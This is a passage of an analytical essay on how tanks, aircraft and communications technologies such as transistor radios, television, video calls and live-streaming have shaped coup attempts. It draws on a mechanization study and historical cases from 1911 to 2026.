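The drawbacks are less obvious, and *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) describes them. Tank units need room for workshops and training, so most are based outside the capital, and others are stationed near a border. Plotters have to bring the tanks in by road, where anyone can see and hear them. Tanks also manoeuvre badly in narrow streets. Civilians blocked the gates of some Turkish bases in 2016 and put up barricades in Moscow in 1991, and tanks could not have driven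 through without a massacre. In 1923, striking workers in Kraków captured one of the three armoured cars that the Polish army had brought in against them.

Some plotters have left their armour behind for these reasons. The Ghanaian officers who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 attacked his residence with infantry to avoid detection. When rebels in Tokyo attacked one general's house in February 1936, their revolt was two hours old and the government still didn't know about it.

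Athens was unusual in having tanks based close by. In 1975, the year after the junta fell, the army moved its armour training unit to the countryside. Choulis and colleagues attribute the move to operational needs, but it also put the tanks farther from parliament.

### Counting coups in mechanized armies

Armour has helped some plotters and exposed others. To find out which effect is larger, Choulis and colleagues compared countries with more and less of it. They measured mechanization, the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers, using an index that Todd Sechser and Elizabeth Saunders had built for odd-numbered years from 1979 to 2001. Choulis and colleagues extended the index to 2019 and filled in each even-numbered year with the average of the years on either side. They also recorded whether each country had at least one coup attempt in a given year, based on the Powell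 and Thyne definition. Of the 6,153 country-years in their data, 155 (2.52%) had one.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. If *p* is the probability of a coup attempt in a given year and *m* is mechanization, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · log(1 + *m*) + controls

A negative *b* means that more heavily mechanized armies attempt fewer coups. The controls are regime type, population, income per head and its growth, military spending and its growth, armed conflict, non-violent protest campaigns, and the time since the last coup attempt. Wealth, for example, lets countries buy more tanks and also makes coups less likely, so leaving out income per head would make tanks look more protective than they are.

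In all five versions of the model, *b* was negative, between −0.48 and −0.60. The version with the full set of controls, which uses 4,415 country-years and ends in 2014, gives an estimate of −0.52, with a standard error of 0.20. The predicted risk of a coup attempt is 3.5% a year with no armour and 1.8% at the third quartile, the level that a quarter of country-years exceed. That level is about 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly three vehicles per 100 soldiers. For the most mechanized army in the data, the predicted risk is another 1.2 percentage points lower.

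Those differences are large for such a rare event, but including mechanization in the model improves its forecasts only slightly. Choulis and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model to three-quarters of the data and used it to predict the rest. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt above a randomly chosen one without an attempt. The average score was 0.822 with mechanization and 0.817 without it, and in three of the ten runs the model did better without it. Other facts about a country, such as its regime and its recent coups, already provide most of the same information.

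Mechanization had no detectable effect on whether attempts succeeded.

### Why would tanks mean fewer coups?

Choulis and colleagues take their possible explanations from Singh's three models of coups. If a coup is like a battle, as one model holds, armour should make plotters more confident and coups more common, but they found that more armour went with fewer coups.

If a coup's success depends on officers' support, armour might help prevent coups by keeping officers content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to please their soldiers this way: "Give them toys." Tanks bring prestige, and buying them creates opportunities for bribes. Armour may also make officers more professional, since crews need long technical training, often far from the capital and its politics. Choulis and colleagues doubt both arguments. New tanks make even a contented army more dangerous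 if it later becomes discontented, and professional officers don't reliably stay out of politics. Other research has linked military academies, a standard mark of professionalism, to more coups.

They prefer an explanation from the coordination model, which is fear of fighting between units. A coup that splits an army with tanks can wreck the capital, while a split in an infantry army may lead to only a few hours of shooting. In Kabul in 1990, a rebel tank brigade fought heavily in the city against the armoured units of a paramilitary police force. Senior officers also know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, so they can more easily doubt a plotter who claims to control everything.

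A calculation with invented payoffs shows how this could deter a plotter. Suppose he values the status quo at 1, a successful coup at 2 and a split army at 0. He will launch the coup if he thinks the chance that the others will follow is better than 50%. If both halves of the army then get tanks, so that a split is worth −2 to him instead of 0, he needs a chance better than 75%, even though he dislikes the government as much as before and his coup is no harder to carry out if the others follow.

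If only the more confident plotters go ahead in mechanized armies, and their confidence is at all accurate, their attempts should succeed more often. Choulis and colleagues found no such difference. They suggest that armour also produces standoffs in which rebels give up to avoid a battle, and that this could cancel the advantage. That is possible, but they did not test whether the two effects offset each other.

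Their main reason for preferring fear over contentment as the explanation is that armies with more tanks attempt fewer coups even when military spending is held constant. That counts against the idea that rulers are simply buying loyalty with money. It doesn't rule out Huntington's argument, which was about toys, because an army with more tanks has more toys even if its budget is the same. Telling the two explanations apart would take evidence about what officers were thinking, such as the interviews Singh did in Ghana. Fear of fighting fits well with how Greek and German officers behaved, but the regression can't confirm it.

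### Do frightened rulers keep the tanks?

Causation could also run the other way. A ruler who expects a coup has good reason not to buy tanks for his army, or to give them to another force instead. Coup-prone countries would then have lightly armed armies, and the data would show the same correlation even if armour did nothing to prevent coups.

*The Shield & Sword of the State* (Choulis, 2021) notes that rulers often give loyal paramilitary forces better equipment than the regular army, and cites Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard as an example. This could distort the mechanization figures. The index counts army troops, marines and naval infantry, so it may miss tanks that a ruler gives to an interior ministry force.

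Choulis and colleagues reply that a ruler can rarely deny his army armour for long, because he needs it against foreign enemies and needs the regular army to balance the guard in case the guard turns on him. Iraq, for example, had a heavily mechanized regular army as well as the Republican Guard. Their result also held when they controlled for coup-proofing, heavily armed rival forces and territorial disputes with neighbours, and when they used a model that lets coup risk and mechanization affect each other.

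These checks make the backward explanation less likely, though I'd stop short of saying they rule it out.

Nobody has data on which units hold the vehicles, so the controls for rival forces are rough. A model can separate the effect of tanks on coup risk from the effect of coup risk on tank purchases only if it includes something that changes how many tanks a country buys without otherwise affecting its coup risk. Few factors meet that condition, because wars, wealth and regime type affect both. Mechanization also changes slowly, so the estimates rest mostly on comparisons between countries, which are weaker evidence than seeing one army's coup risk fall as its tanks arrive.

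The data also start in 1979, after the peak years for coups and long after most armies got their first tanks, so they can't show whether tanks made coups more likely when tanks were new.

### Common in coups, but not a cause of more of them

The many photographs of tanks in coups cannot show that tanks make coups more likely, because they leave out the years in which armies had tanks and did not attempt a coup.

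Tanks can appear in most coup attempts even if countries whose armies have them face a lower risk of coups. The mechanization study predicts a 1.8% annual risk of a coup attempt at the third quartile of mechanization and 3.5% with no armour. At those rates, 4,000 country-years at the third quartile would produce 72 attempts, and 1,000 without armour would produce 35. If plotters used armour whenever their army had it, tanks would appear in 72 of the 107 attempts, or about two-thirds.

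Armour can still decide a particular coup even if the overall risk of coups is lower. Pattakos's tanks may well have been decisive in Athens, and tanks may have deterred officers elsewhere from attempting a coup.

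## Aircraft and helicopters

Tanks have to drive into a capital, where people may see them coming, but a pilot can be over the palace within minutes of taking off. Several groups of airmen have tried to bring down a government this way, and most of them failed and fled abroad the same day.

Italy was the first country to use aeroplanes in war, in Libya. Captain Carlo Piazza flew over Ottoman positions near Tripoli on 23 October 1911, and on 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four small bombs by hand. By early 1912 Italian airmen were also dropping leaflets. A few armies had bought aeroplanes in 1909 and 1910, so lags counted from 1911 may be a year or two short.

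### Leaflets, bombs and passengers

On 15 December 1930, republican officers took over Cuatro Vientos, the military aerodrome outside Madrid, as part of a national rising against the Spanish monarchy. General Gonzalo Queipo de Llano led them, along with Ramón Franco, a celebrated airman and the brother of the future dictator. The rising was already in trouble because the garrison at Jaca, in the Pyrenees, had rebelled three days too early and lost. The airmen scattered leaflets over Madrid announcing a republic. Franco also flew to the royal palace with bombs but brought them back because, he said, he saw civilians in the square below. The general strike meant to support them never started. When loyal troops closed in on the aerodrome, the leaders flew to Portugal.

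Cuatro Vientos came 19 years after Libya, but aircraft had already been used politically. Planes seem to have dropped leaflets over Buenos Aires three months earlier, during General José Félix Uriburu's successful coup. In the São Paulo revolt of July 1924, federal aircraft bombed the city, and the rebels sent a plane towards Rio de Janeiro with leaflets and explosives, but engine trouble forced it down on the way. German government forces reportedly used aircraft against insurgents in Berlin in March 1919. Like the tanks used that spring, those planes count as an earlier case only if the fighting is classed as irregular retention rather than civil war.

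Of the three uses, carrying troops has the longest lag. Britain had purpose-built troop carriers in Iraq from 1922, and the first large political airlift came in 1936. Aircraft carried single passengers much sooner. In March 1920 a pilot flew Adolf Hitler, then an army propagandist, from Munich to Berlin to meet the Kapp plotters, who were giving up by the time he arrived.

| Use | First military use | Earliest political use found | Lag |
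| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombing | 1911 | Berlin 1919, or São Paulo 1924 | 8 or 13 years |
| Leaflets | 1912 | São Paulo revolt, 1924 | 12 years |
| Carrying troops | 1922 | Spain, 1936 | 14 years |

All of these are upper limits. The differences between them are too small to mean much, because one forgotten flight in the 1920s could easily change any of them.

### Franco's airlift, 1936

The Spanish generals who rebelled in July 1936 took about a third of the country but failed in Madrid, Barcelona and most of the industrial towns. Their best troops, the Army of Africa's 30,000 or so men, were in Spanish Morocco under General Francisco Franco, who had flown there from the Canary Islands in a plane chartered in England. He could not ship them across the strait because sailors on most of the navy's warships had overpowered their officers and kept the fleet for the Republic.

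Within days, a handful of Spanish aircraft began ferrying soldiers, a few at a time, to Seville, which Queipo de Llano was holding with a very small force. Franco asked Germany and Italy for transport planes. Hitler agreed on the night of 25 July and sent twenty Junkers Ju 52s. Mussolini sent twelve Savoia-Marchetti bombers, of which nine arrived. The Junkers normally seated 17, but the crews carried about twice as many by having the men sit on the floor. By mid-October German crews had flown between 13,000 and 14,000 soldiers to the mainland, with artillery and several hundred tons of supplies.

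Troops from Morocco marched north from Seville at the start of August, linked up with the rebels in northern Spain, and reached the edge of Madrid in early November. Without them, the southern rebels would have faced a much larger, if badly organised, opponent, and the coup would probably have collapsed in the south, and perhaps everywhere. Instead it became a civil war that lasted until 1939.

I'd count the airlift as decisive, which few other uses of aircraft in coups have been. The blockade was not complete, and on 5 August a small convoy protected by the Italian bombers carried between 1,600 and 3,000 men across by sea. At the end of September rebel cruisers drove the Republic's ships out of the strait altogether, so Franco would have got his army over eventually. But the coup had already half failed, and two months was a very long time to wait.

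The number of people who had to agree matters here too. A warship needed hundreds of sailors, and the sailors had refused, but a transport plane needed a crew of only three or four, and Franco could borrow crews from abroad.

### Four attempts led from the air

| Attempt | Who flew | Support on the ground | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buenos Aires, June 1955 | Naval airmen, joined by some air force crews | A few hundred marines | Failed |
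| Morocco, August 1972 | Fighter pilots from one air base | Almost none | Failed |
| Santiago, September 1973 | The air force | Army, navy and police | Succeeded |
| Venezuela, November 1992 | Many air force crews | Scattered units and some civilians | Failed |

On 16 June 1955 about thirty Argentine naval aircraft bombed the presidential palace in Buenos Aires and the square in front of it, hoping to kill President Juan Perón. Low cloud had delayed them for hours, and Perón had moved to the army ministry nearby. The bombs killed more than 300 people, most of them civilians. Marines tried to storm the palace but met loyal soldiers with armoured vehicles, and the airmen flew to Uruguay. Perón fell three months later, when army garrisons rebelled inland and the navy threatened to shell the capital. Unlike the June attempt, this one had troops who could hold territory.

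On 16 August 1972, Moroccan plotters tried to kill King Hassan II by shooting down his Boeing 727 as he flew home from France. F-5 fighters from the base at Kénitra opened fire and badly damaged the airliner. Someone on board then radioed that the king was dead and begged the pilots to spare the others. Accounts differ on who spoke, and some credit the king himself. The pilots believed the false message, an example of what Singh calls "making a fact", and broke off the attack. The airliner landed at Rabat. When the pilots learned the truth, they strafed the airport and a royal palace, but Hassan had escaped. The government blamed the defence minister, General Mohamed Oufkir, for the plot. He was dead by the next morning, officially by suicide.

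Even if the plotters had killed Hassan, they would still have needed the army to accept whoever replaced him. Oufkir may have been counting on his rank to win that acceptance.

Santiago is the case where the coup succeeded, but the air force was only one of several forces behind it. On the morning of 11 September 1973, Hawker Hunter jets attacked the transmitters of radio stations that supported President Salvador Allende, and around noon they fired rockets into La Moneda, the presidential palace. By then the chiefs of the army, navy and air force were acting together, the police had joined them, and tanks and infantry surrounded the palace, which had a few dozen defenders. The rockets set the palace on fire and probably shortened the siege, but soldiers still had to go in on foot. Inside, they found that Allende had killed himself.

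Venezuela's rebels had more aircraft than the others but did no better. On 27 November 1992, officers led by an admiral and an air force general seized the main air base at Maracay, and their planes attacked the presidential palace in Caracas and other government buildings. Two pilots loyal to President Carlos Andrés Pérez got their F-16s away from the base and shot down several of the rebels' slower planes. Most of the army did not join the rebels, and loyal troops retook Maracay by the evening. About 170 people died by the official count. General Francisco Visconti and more than ninety others escaped to Peru in a transport plane.

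Airmen in these attempts could destroy a building or frighten the people in it, but they couldn't arrest a minister, guard a television studio or stop a loyal battalion from driving into town. After an hour or two they had to return for fuel to airfields that infantry could capture. The attempts at Cuatro Vientos and Maracay ended when troops took the airfields, and troops also surrounded the base at Kénitra.

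The coordination model suggests that air raids have another weakness. A raid is as public as any broadcast because everyone in the capital hears it, but an undecided colonel can't tell from it what the next regiment is doing. He may well conclude that the plotters are bombing because they have no soldiers. Pilots with enough fuel to reach Uruguay or Peru also risk less than a general who announces a coup in person.

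Four famous cases can't establish a success rate, and the pattern depends on how "led from the air" is defined. Plotters in Baghdad in February 1963 and in Kabul in April 1978 also sent jets against the seat of government, but they had tanks in the streets at the same time. Both coups succeeded, which fits the view that aircraft help a coup that already has troops, but also the view that the troops alone were enough. In 2016 plotters flew jets over Ankara, and their coup failed.

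### Aircraft in defence of rulers

Rulers have an easier task than plotters, because they usually need to stop a takeover rather than carry one out. They can also call on foreign aircraft. In February 1964 France flew in paratroopers who restored Gabon's president, Léon M'ba, within about two days of his overthrow. In December 1989 rebels in Manila bombed President Corazon Aquino's palace from old propeller planes. American Phantom jets then flew low over the rebel-held air bases, with orders to fire on anything that took off, and the raids stopped without the Americans firing.

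Benin's government asked Nigeria for similar help on 7 December 2025. Soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri had attacked the presidential palace in Cotonou around dawn, and the Republican Guard had driven them off in less than an hour. The soldiers then went to the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. AFP's *Nigerian presidency confirms military intervention in Benin* (2025) reports that Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, sent fighter jets to "take over the airspace" and help drive the plotters out of the television station and a military camp. The trade outlet Military Africa reports that Benin's troops were still fighting at the time, and that the foreign minister wanted a precise strike because many civilians lived around the barracks.

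At least some of the "fighter jets" were probably Super Tucanos, which are propeller-driven light attack planes. Later reporting identified them as the aircraft that strafed the camp at Togbin and returned some hours later with a drone. U.S. Africa Command's *U.S.-made A-29 Super Tucano aircraft inducted into Nigerian Air Force* (2021) records that Nigeria inducted the planes on 31 August 2021, four years before they were used in this way. The case is weak evidence about new technology, because Nigeria has had an air force since 1964 and the Super Tucano does a job that older aircraft also did.

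Sources disagree about how much the strikes mattered. Gulf News' *Rebels held Army Chief Gen. Abou Issa and Col. Faizou Gomina* called them decisive. Sources quoted in Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025) described them more as a deterrent, saying airmen dropped explosives partly to scare the mutineers into retreat. Jamestown's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* credits Nigerian air support with keeping the plotters out of the main airport and says no foreign ground troops were needed. But in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, Nnamdi Obasi of the International Crisis Group writes that Nigeria sent troops to Cotonou at the same time as the aircraft, under the regional bloc ECOWAS. Both may be right if the soldiers crossed the border after the plotters had lost the important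 fights, which seems to be roughly what happened.

The plotters had failed at the palace before Nigerian aircraft arrived, so the Republican Guard probably deserves most of the credit for stopping the coup. The Nigerian air strikes kept the survivors from regrouping at Togbin. They also made it clear to every undecided Beninese officer that backing Tigri now meant fighting Nigeria.

In Niger, mutinous soldiers, mostly from the special forces, began by seizing Base 101, the air base at Niamey's airport, during the night of 28–29 August 2026. They held it until Saturday evening, hoping that other units would join them, but none did, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026). The base housed military aircraft and drones (The Jerusalem Post's *Niger army regains control of airbase after Saturday attack*). Its capture may have kept the junta from using them, but there seem to be no reports that the mutineers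 flew any. Without pilots, the base would have been of little use to them against the palace, 12 kilometres away.

The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the base and resisted for hours. Russia's Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry with 200 to 300 people in Niger, then intervened with "ground and aerial support", according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) thought either side could have won until then.

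The makeup of the aerial support is only partly known. *Mutinerie au Niger* (Amoussou, 2026) reports what two sources told Reuters. One said that the Russians had used kamikaze drones, which explode on their targets, and the other that at least one drone strike had helped push mutineers to surrender. None of the main accounts mentions a crewed plane or helicopter taking part, so it is not known whether any did. Algeria sent two patrols of crewed Su-30 fighters, according to APS's *On instructions of President Tebboune, Algeria dispatches two fighter jet patrols*, but they arrived on the Sunday, when the fighting was over.

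Analysts disagree on whether this was a mutiny or a coup attempt. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) finds too little public evidence of an organised plan to take power, while Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), leans towards a coup attempt. He also describes a day of rumours that army units might change sides, with many people waiting to see what would happen. If he is right, the Russian intervention may have mattered as much for its effect on those people as for the targets it hit. The intervention as a whole was probably decisive, but the drones alone may not have been, since their effect can't be separated from that of the ground troops who fought alongside them.

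### How many people have to cooperate?

Half a dozen pilots who join a coup can deliver more explosive from combat aircraft than an infantry battalion can, but each pilot depends on mechanics, armourers, fuel crews, controllers and the guards at the gate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 6 pilots and 60 ground staff, and that each person who knows its purpose independently has a 2% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If only the pilots know, the chance that nobody does either is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. If all 66 know, it is 0.98⁶⁶, or about 26%. Plotters therefore do best when they can pass the attack off as routine. Ground crews arm and fuel aircraft every day without asking where the aircraft are going, and fighters taking off to meet a king's plane could pass for an escort. Colonel Songsuradet similarly used a false story and an air of authority to empty a barracks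 in Bangkok.

Helicopters can reduce the number further. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1976, Argentina's president, Isabel Perón, boarded a helicopter at the palace to go home. The crew landed at the city airport instead, where officers arrested her. American forces were using helicopters by 1944, so it took at most 32 years for them to be used this way, and there are very likely earlier cases.

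Because few people can fly military aircraft, a single pilot's refusal can also block an attack. In February 2011 two Libyan air force colonels flew their Mirage jets to Malta and said they had been ordered to bomb protesters in Benghazi. An infantry commander whose men refuse to fire can look for others, but Muammar Gaddafi could not replace fighter pilots the same day. Ramón Franco likewise decided not to bomb the palace in 1930, although he wanted the coup to succeed.

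Rulers and plotters can get around such vetoes by using foreign airmen. German crews had no stake in Spanish politics and no relatives in Madrid. The same was largely true of the Nigerians over Cotonou and the Russians in Niamey. Undecided officers at home still had to choose a side, but nobody in the country had to persuade the aircrews, who answered to a foreign government. A ruler who relies on foreign crews needs that government's consent each time.

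## Television, portable radios and phones in coups that failed

Plotters could capture transmitters, tanks and aircraft because the state kept them in known places. They had more trouble with equipment that belonged to ordinary people, or that a ruler could reach from wherever he was. Between 1961 and 2024, four coup attempts and one attempted self-coup, in South Korea, failed partly for this reason.

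| Takeover | Newest technology used against it | In public use there since | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algiers, April 1961 | Transistor radio | 1956 | 5 |
| Madrid and Valencia, February 1981 | Television | 1956 | 25 |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Computer network | 1990 | 1 |
| Istanbul and Ankara, July 2016 | Smartphone video call | 2010 | 6 |
| Seoul, December 2024 | Live-streaming | 2006 | 18 |

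The last column gives the age of each technology at the time of the coup, which can be longer than the time it took to be first used politically. Television, for example, had been used against a coup before 1981. In 1961, the French president's speech against the Algiers generals went out on television as well as radio, 25 years after the BBC began a regular television service.

### Algiers, 1961

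On the night of 21 April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the rebels took over every radio station and newspaper in the colony. In a report printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), a Swiss consul wrote that Radio Algiers went silent and that consulates lost their telephone, telegraph and postal links abroad. The consul learned of the takeover from a mainland radio station.

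Conscripts in Algeria could also hear broadcasts from mainland France. Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* dates the first portable transistor radio to 1954 in the United States and 1956 in France, where sales boomed only in 1959 and 1960. Older sets were heavy and fragile, but the new ones ran for up to six months on torch batteries, so soldiers could use them in the hills. Men often pooled their money to buy one and listened in the kitchens. Most preferred commercial stations such as Radio Monte-Carlo to the army's own programmes.

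On 23 April de Gaulle, in uniform, announced that he was assuming full powers and forbade all French people, especially soldiers, to carry out the rebels' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo repeated the speech every hour. The generals also appealed to the conscripts, promising them shorter service.

In his speech, de Gaulle told the conscripts that they could lawfully disobey their officers, though he probably changed few minds about Algeria, since most of them already wanted to go home. Because the speech was repeated and the men listened in groups, each could also assume that soldiers at other posts had heard it.

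Louis Mouillé was a gendarmerie captain in Constantine during the putsch. In *Alger ne répond plus !* (2016), he recalls that the Foreign Legion and the paratroopers joined the revolt, while elsewhere the officers were divided and the men openly hostile to it. He lists transistor radios as one reason the putsch failed. Some months earlier, his gendarmes, expecting a revolt, had also hidden powerful radio sets in a barracks attic outside the city. During the putsch, he used them to tell Paris which regiments were still loyal.

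Brazzoduro thinks the information minister, Louis Terrenoire, went too far in calling the outcome a "victory of transistors", and the other evidence supports him. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, pilots flew more than half of the military transport and fighter planes out of Algeria, conscripts stayed in barracks, and officials hid files. France also blockaded the colony, and a senior banker told the Swiss consul that petrol, milk and medicines would soon run short. The generals gave up on the night of 25 April.

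### Madrid and Valencia, 1981

At about 6:20 p.m. on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and some 200 Civil Guards stormed the Spanish parliament and took the government hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters claimed to be acting for King Juan Carlos, so every other commander needed to know whether that was true.

During Spain's attempted coup of February 1981, many officers learned by telephone that the king didn't support it, hours before he went on television. Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981) includes testimony from the king's secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo, who rang the general in charge of the armoured division near Madrid. The general asked whether Alfonso Armada, a plotter who had long been close to the king, was at the palace. Fernández Campo said that he wasn't and that nobody expected him. "Ah, that changes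 the situation," the general replied. The king then spoke to the regional commanders himself, and once he knew where they stood, he decided to address the country.

RTVE was Spain's only television broadcaster at the time (Darias and Rodríguez Ortega, 2021, *Delivering a Coup D'état*), and soldiers had already occupied it. According to a press report from that night, *Dispositivos militares «tomaron» para su protección los edificios de Rtve*, a captain arrived with armoured vehicles at 7:45 p.m. He ordered RTVE's radio station to play only military music and its television service to drop the news. He left about an hour and a half later on his superiors' instructions. Fernández Campo testified that the head of the royal household had meanwhile phoned the unit's colonel, who promised to withdraw the men.

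The king appeared on television at 1:14 a.m. in the uniform of a captain general. ABC's *Mensaje del Rey a los españoles* (1981) shows that he mostly read out an order he had already sent to the regional commanders. The commanders learned little about his position from the broadcast, but they did learn that all the others had received the same order and that the whole country now knew about it.

The speech also committed the king to opposing the coup. If he had opposed it only in private, he could still have accepted it the next morning. A few minutes after the speech, he sent Milans written orders to withdraw, which included the words "after this message I can no longer turn back". Milans pulled his troops back before dawn, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

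Healy, a sociologist writing in 2016, calls the broadcast decisive, but I think it only hastened the coup's end, because most of the commanders had apparently made up their minds by then. The plotters had also fallen out. Around midnight Armada went into parliament to propose a government that he would lead, and Tejero turned him away.

The Spanish government opened its files on the coup in February 2026 (La Moncloa, *The Government of Spain declassifies documentation on the attempted coup d'état*, 2026). Junquera and Amat's *Los archivos secretos del 23-F avalan el papel de Juan Carlos I* (2026) concludes that the files confirm the king's fundamental part in the coup's failure. But the 153 documents include no transcripts of his calls to the eleven regional commanders, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). The king has since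 written that half of the commanders favoured the coup but would not go against him, which the files cannot verify. If he is right, his personal standing mattered more than the medium he used. One document of doubtful authorship, supposedly the plotters' own review, lists leaving him free as their first mistake.

### Moscow, 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they had taken charge. They were holding him in Crimea with his telephones cut off. Tanks entered Moscow, and state television showed *Swan Lake*. But the plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election two months earlier. They also left telephones working in the Russian parliament building, where he made his base.

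Around midday Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside and called the takeover an illegal coup. His staff faxed and photocopied his appeal, and Muscovites handed copies to the tank crews. Relcom, a computer network that Soviet programmers had started a year earlier, carried the text to other cities and abroad. Yeltsin also telephoned army commanders and foreign leaders.

The plotters controlled television, but its broadcasts still hurt them. That evening the main news programme showed Yeltsin on the tank. Viewers also saw the plotters' press conference, where the hands of their acting president, Gennady Yanayev, shook visibly. An officer thousands of kilometres away could learn from the official channel that the new rulers were nervous and that their main opponent was free.

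The Relcom computer network was the newest technology and probably the least important, because its users were mainly scientists and programmers, who commanded no troops. The KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the parliament building, several generals stalled, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. After three young men died in the streets, the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw on 21 August. Yeltsin's election and his freedom to speak probably did more to sway these men than any one technology.

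### Istanbul and Ankara, 2016

The Turkish plotters also had new technology. On the evening of 15 July 2016 they flew F-16s low over Ankara and blocked a Bosphorus bridge with tanks, while officers shared orders and progress reports in a WhatsApp group. Shortly after midnight, soldiers at the state broadcaster, TRT, forced a newsreader to announce that the armed forces had taken power.

Fifty years earlier, most Turks would have heard only the TRT announcement. But the prime minister had already told a private channel that a coup attempt was under way and would fail. A few minutes after the announcement, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast, made a FaceTime video call to a presenter at CNN Türk. She held her phone up to the studio camera, and he asked people to go out to the squares and airports.

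Television made Erdoğan's FaceTime call public, which partly answers Singh's doubt about social media, that it spreads information privately. Healy compares the call to the Spanish king's speech and notes that Erdoğan apparently couldn't reach a studio. Viewers learned that he was alive and free, contrary to rumour. Live streams on Facebook and Periscope then showed them that other people had answered his appeal. Many of the soldiers had thought they were on an exercise, but crowds now told them that their president called what they were doing treason.

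The plotters seem to have understood the danger too late. They bombed the ground station of Türksat, the satellite operator, but the private channels kept broadcasting. Soldiers landed by helicopter at CNN Türk's building and took the channel off the air for a while, but only about three hours after the call.

The plotters had other problems and might have failed anyway. They feared that the plot had leaked and began several hours early, when the streets were still busy. The chief of the general staff, whom they had taken prisoner, refused to lead them. Commandos reached Erdoğan's hotel after he had left. Most of the army and nearly all the police stayed loyal, and mosques also called people into the streets. About 250 people died opposing the coup. Healy remarks that if the coup had succeeded, the picture of a president on a tiny screen would have looked desperate.

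### Seoul, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The army banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under its control. But the constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of parliament demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could get into the chamber before soldiers cleared it.

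The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed his journey to the National Assembly, asked citizens to come too, and kept filming as he climbed over the fence. Thousands came. Journalists and bystanders streamed the helicopters landing and special forces breaking in through the windows. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

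The streams told citizens where to go and showed them that lawmakers were still getting in. Soldiers could see that much of the country was watching them. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. He and his men had grown up with the memory of Gwangju, where troops killed large numbers of protesters in 1980. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Yoon had also sent too few men, too late, and nobody had cut the mobile network.

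### A forecast made after Turkey

Four days after the Turkish attempt, the political scientist Joshua Tucker set out in *Tweeting Turkey* (2016) how social media might affect coups. He combined Singh's argument that plotters must make success look inevitable with Timur Kuran's idea that each person joins a protest once enough others have joined.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has ten garrison commanders. Two start a coup. Three more will join if they believe at least four garrisons have joined, and the other five will join if they believe at least five have. If the plotters control all the news, they can claim five garrisons, and everyone joins. If phones show that only two garrisons have moved, nobody else joins. The plotters could still win by recruiting two of the three who need to see four garrisons in advance, because those four garrisons would bring in the fifth, and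 five would bring in the rest. But four commanders would then have to keep the plot secret instead of two.

From this reasoning, Tucker predicted that there would be fewer coup attempts, that more of them would fail, and that successful ones would need more committed participants at the start. He expected all three effects to be stronger where more people used social media, but allowed that the outcome might differ under unelected governments with little support.

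The better-known coup attempts since the start of 2020 give a rough test.

| Year | Succeeded | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Mali | – |
| 2021 | Myanmar, Mali, Guinea, Sudan (October) | Niger, Sudan (September) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 2023 | Niger, Gabon | Sierra Leone |
| 2024 | – | Bolivia |
| 2025 | Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau | Benin |
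| 2026 | – | Niger |

The table omits two borderline events: the army's takeover in Chad in 2021, after the president died of wounds suffered at the front, and an exile's attack on the presidency in Kinshasa in 2024. Of the 19 attempts listed, 11 (58%) succeeded, compared with just under 50% in Powell and Thyne's data for 1950–2010. This difference is the opposite of what the first prediction implies. But with so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and small failed attempts are easy to overlook.

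The success rate of coups is a poor test of Tucker's argument, because high and low rates can both be made to fit it. Tucker also reasoned that plotters would learn, so in the long run the few remaining attempts would be more likely to succeed.

The number of attempts is a fairer test of the forecast, which has done badly by that measure. There were nineteen attempts in seven years, or nearly three a year, slightly above the rough average since 2010. There might have been more without social media, but these figures are no evidence of that.

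Nobody publishes reliable counts of conspirators, so the second prediction is hard to check. Niger's coup of July 2023 doesn't look like a large conspiracy. The presidential guard detained the president, and the army command backed the guard the next day, saying that it wanted to avoid bloodshed. The army joined the side that seemed to be winning, as armies did in coups before smartphones. Most of the successful coups took place in poor African countries where fewer people are online than in Turkey, which fits the fourth prediction about social media use. But poor countries had more coups long before the internet, so low internet use may not be the reason. Myanmar's coup fits the prediction poorly, because it succeeded even though Facebook was the main source of news for millions of people there.

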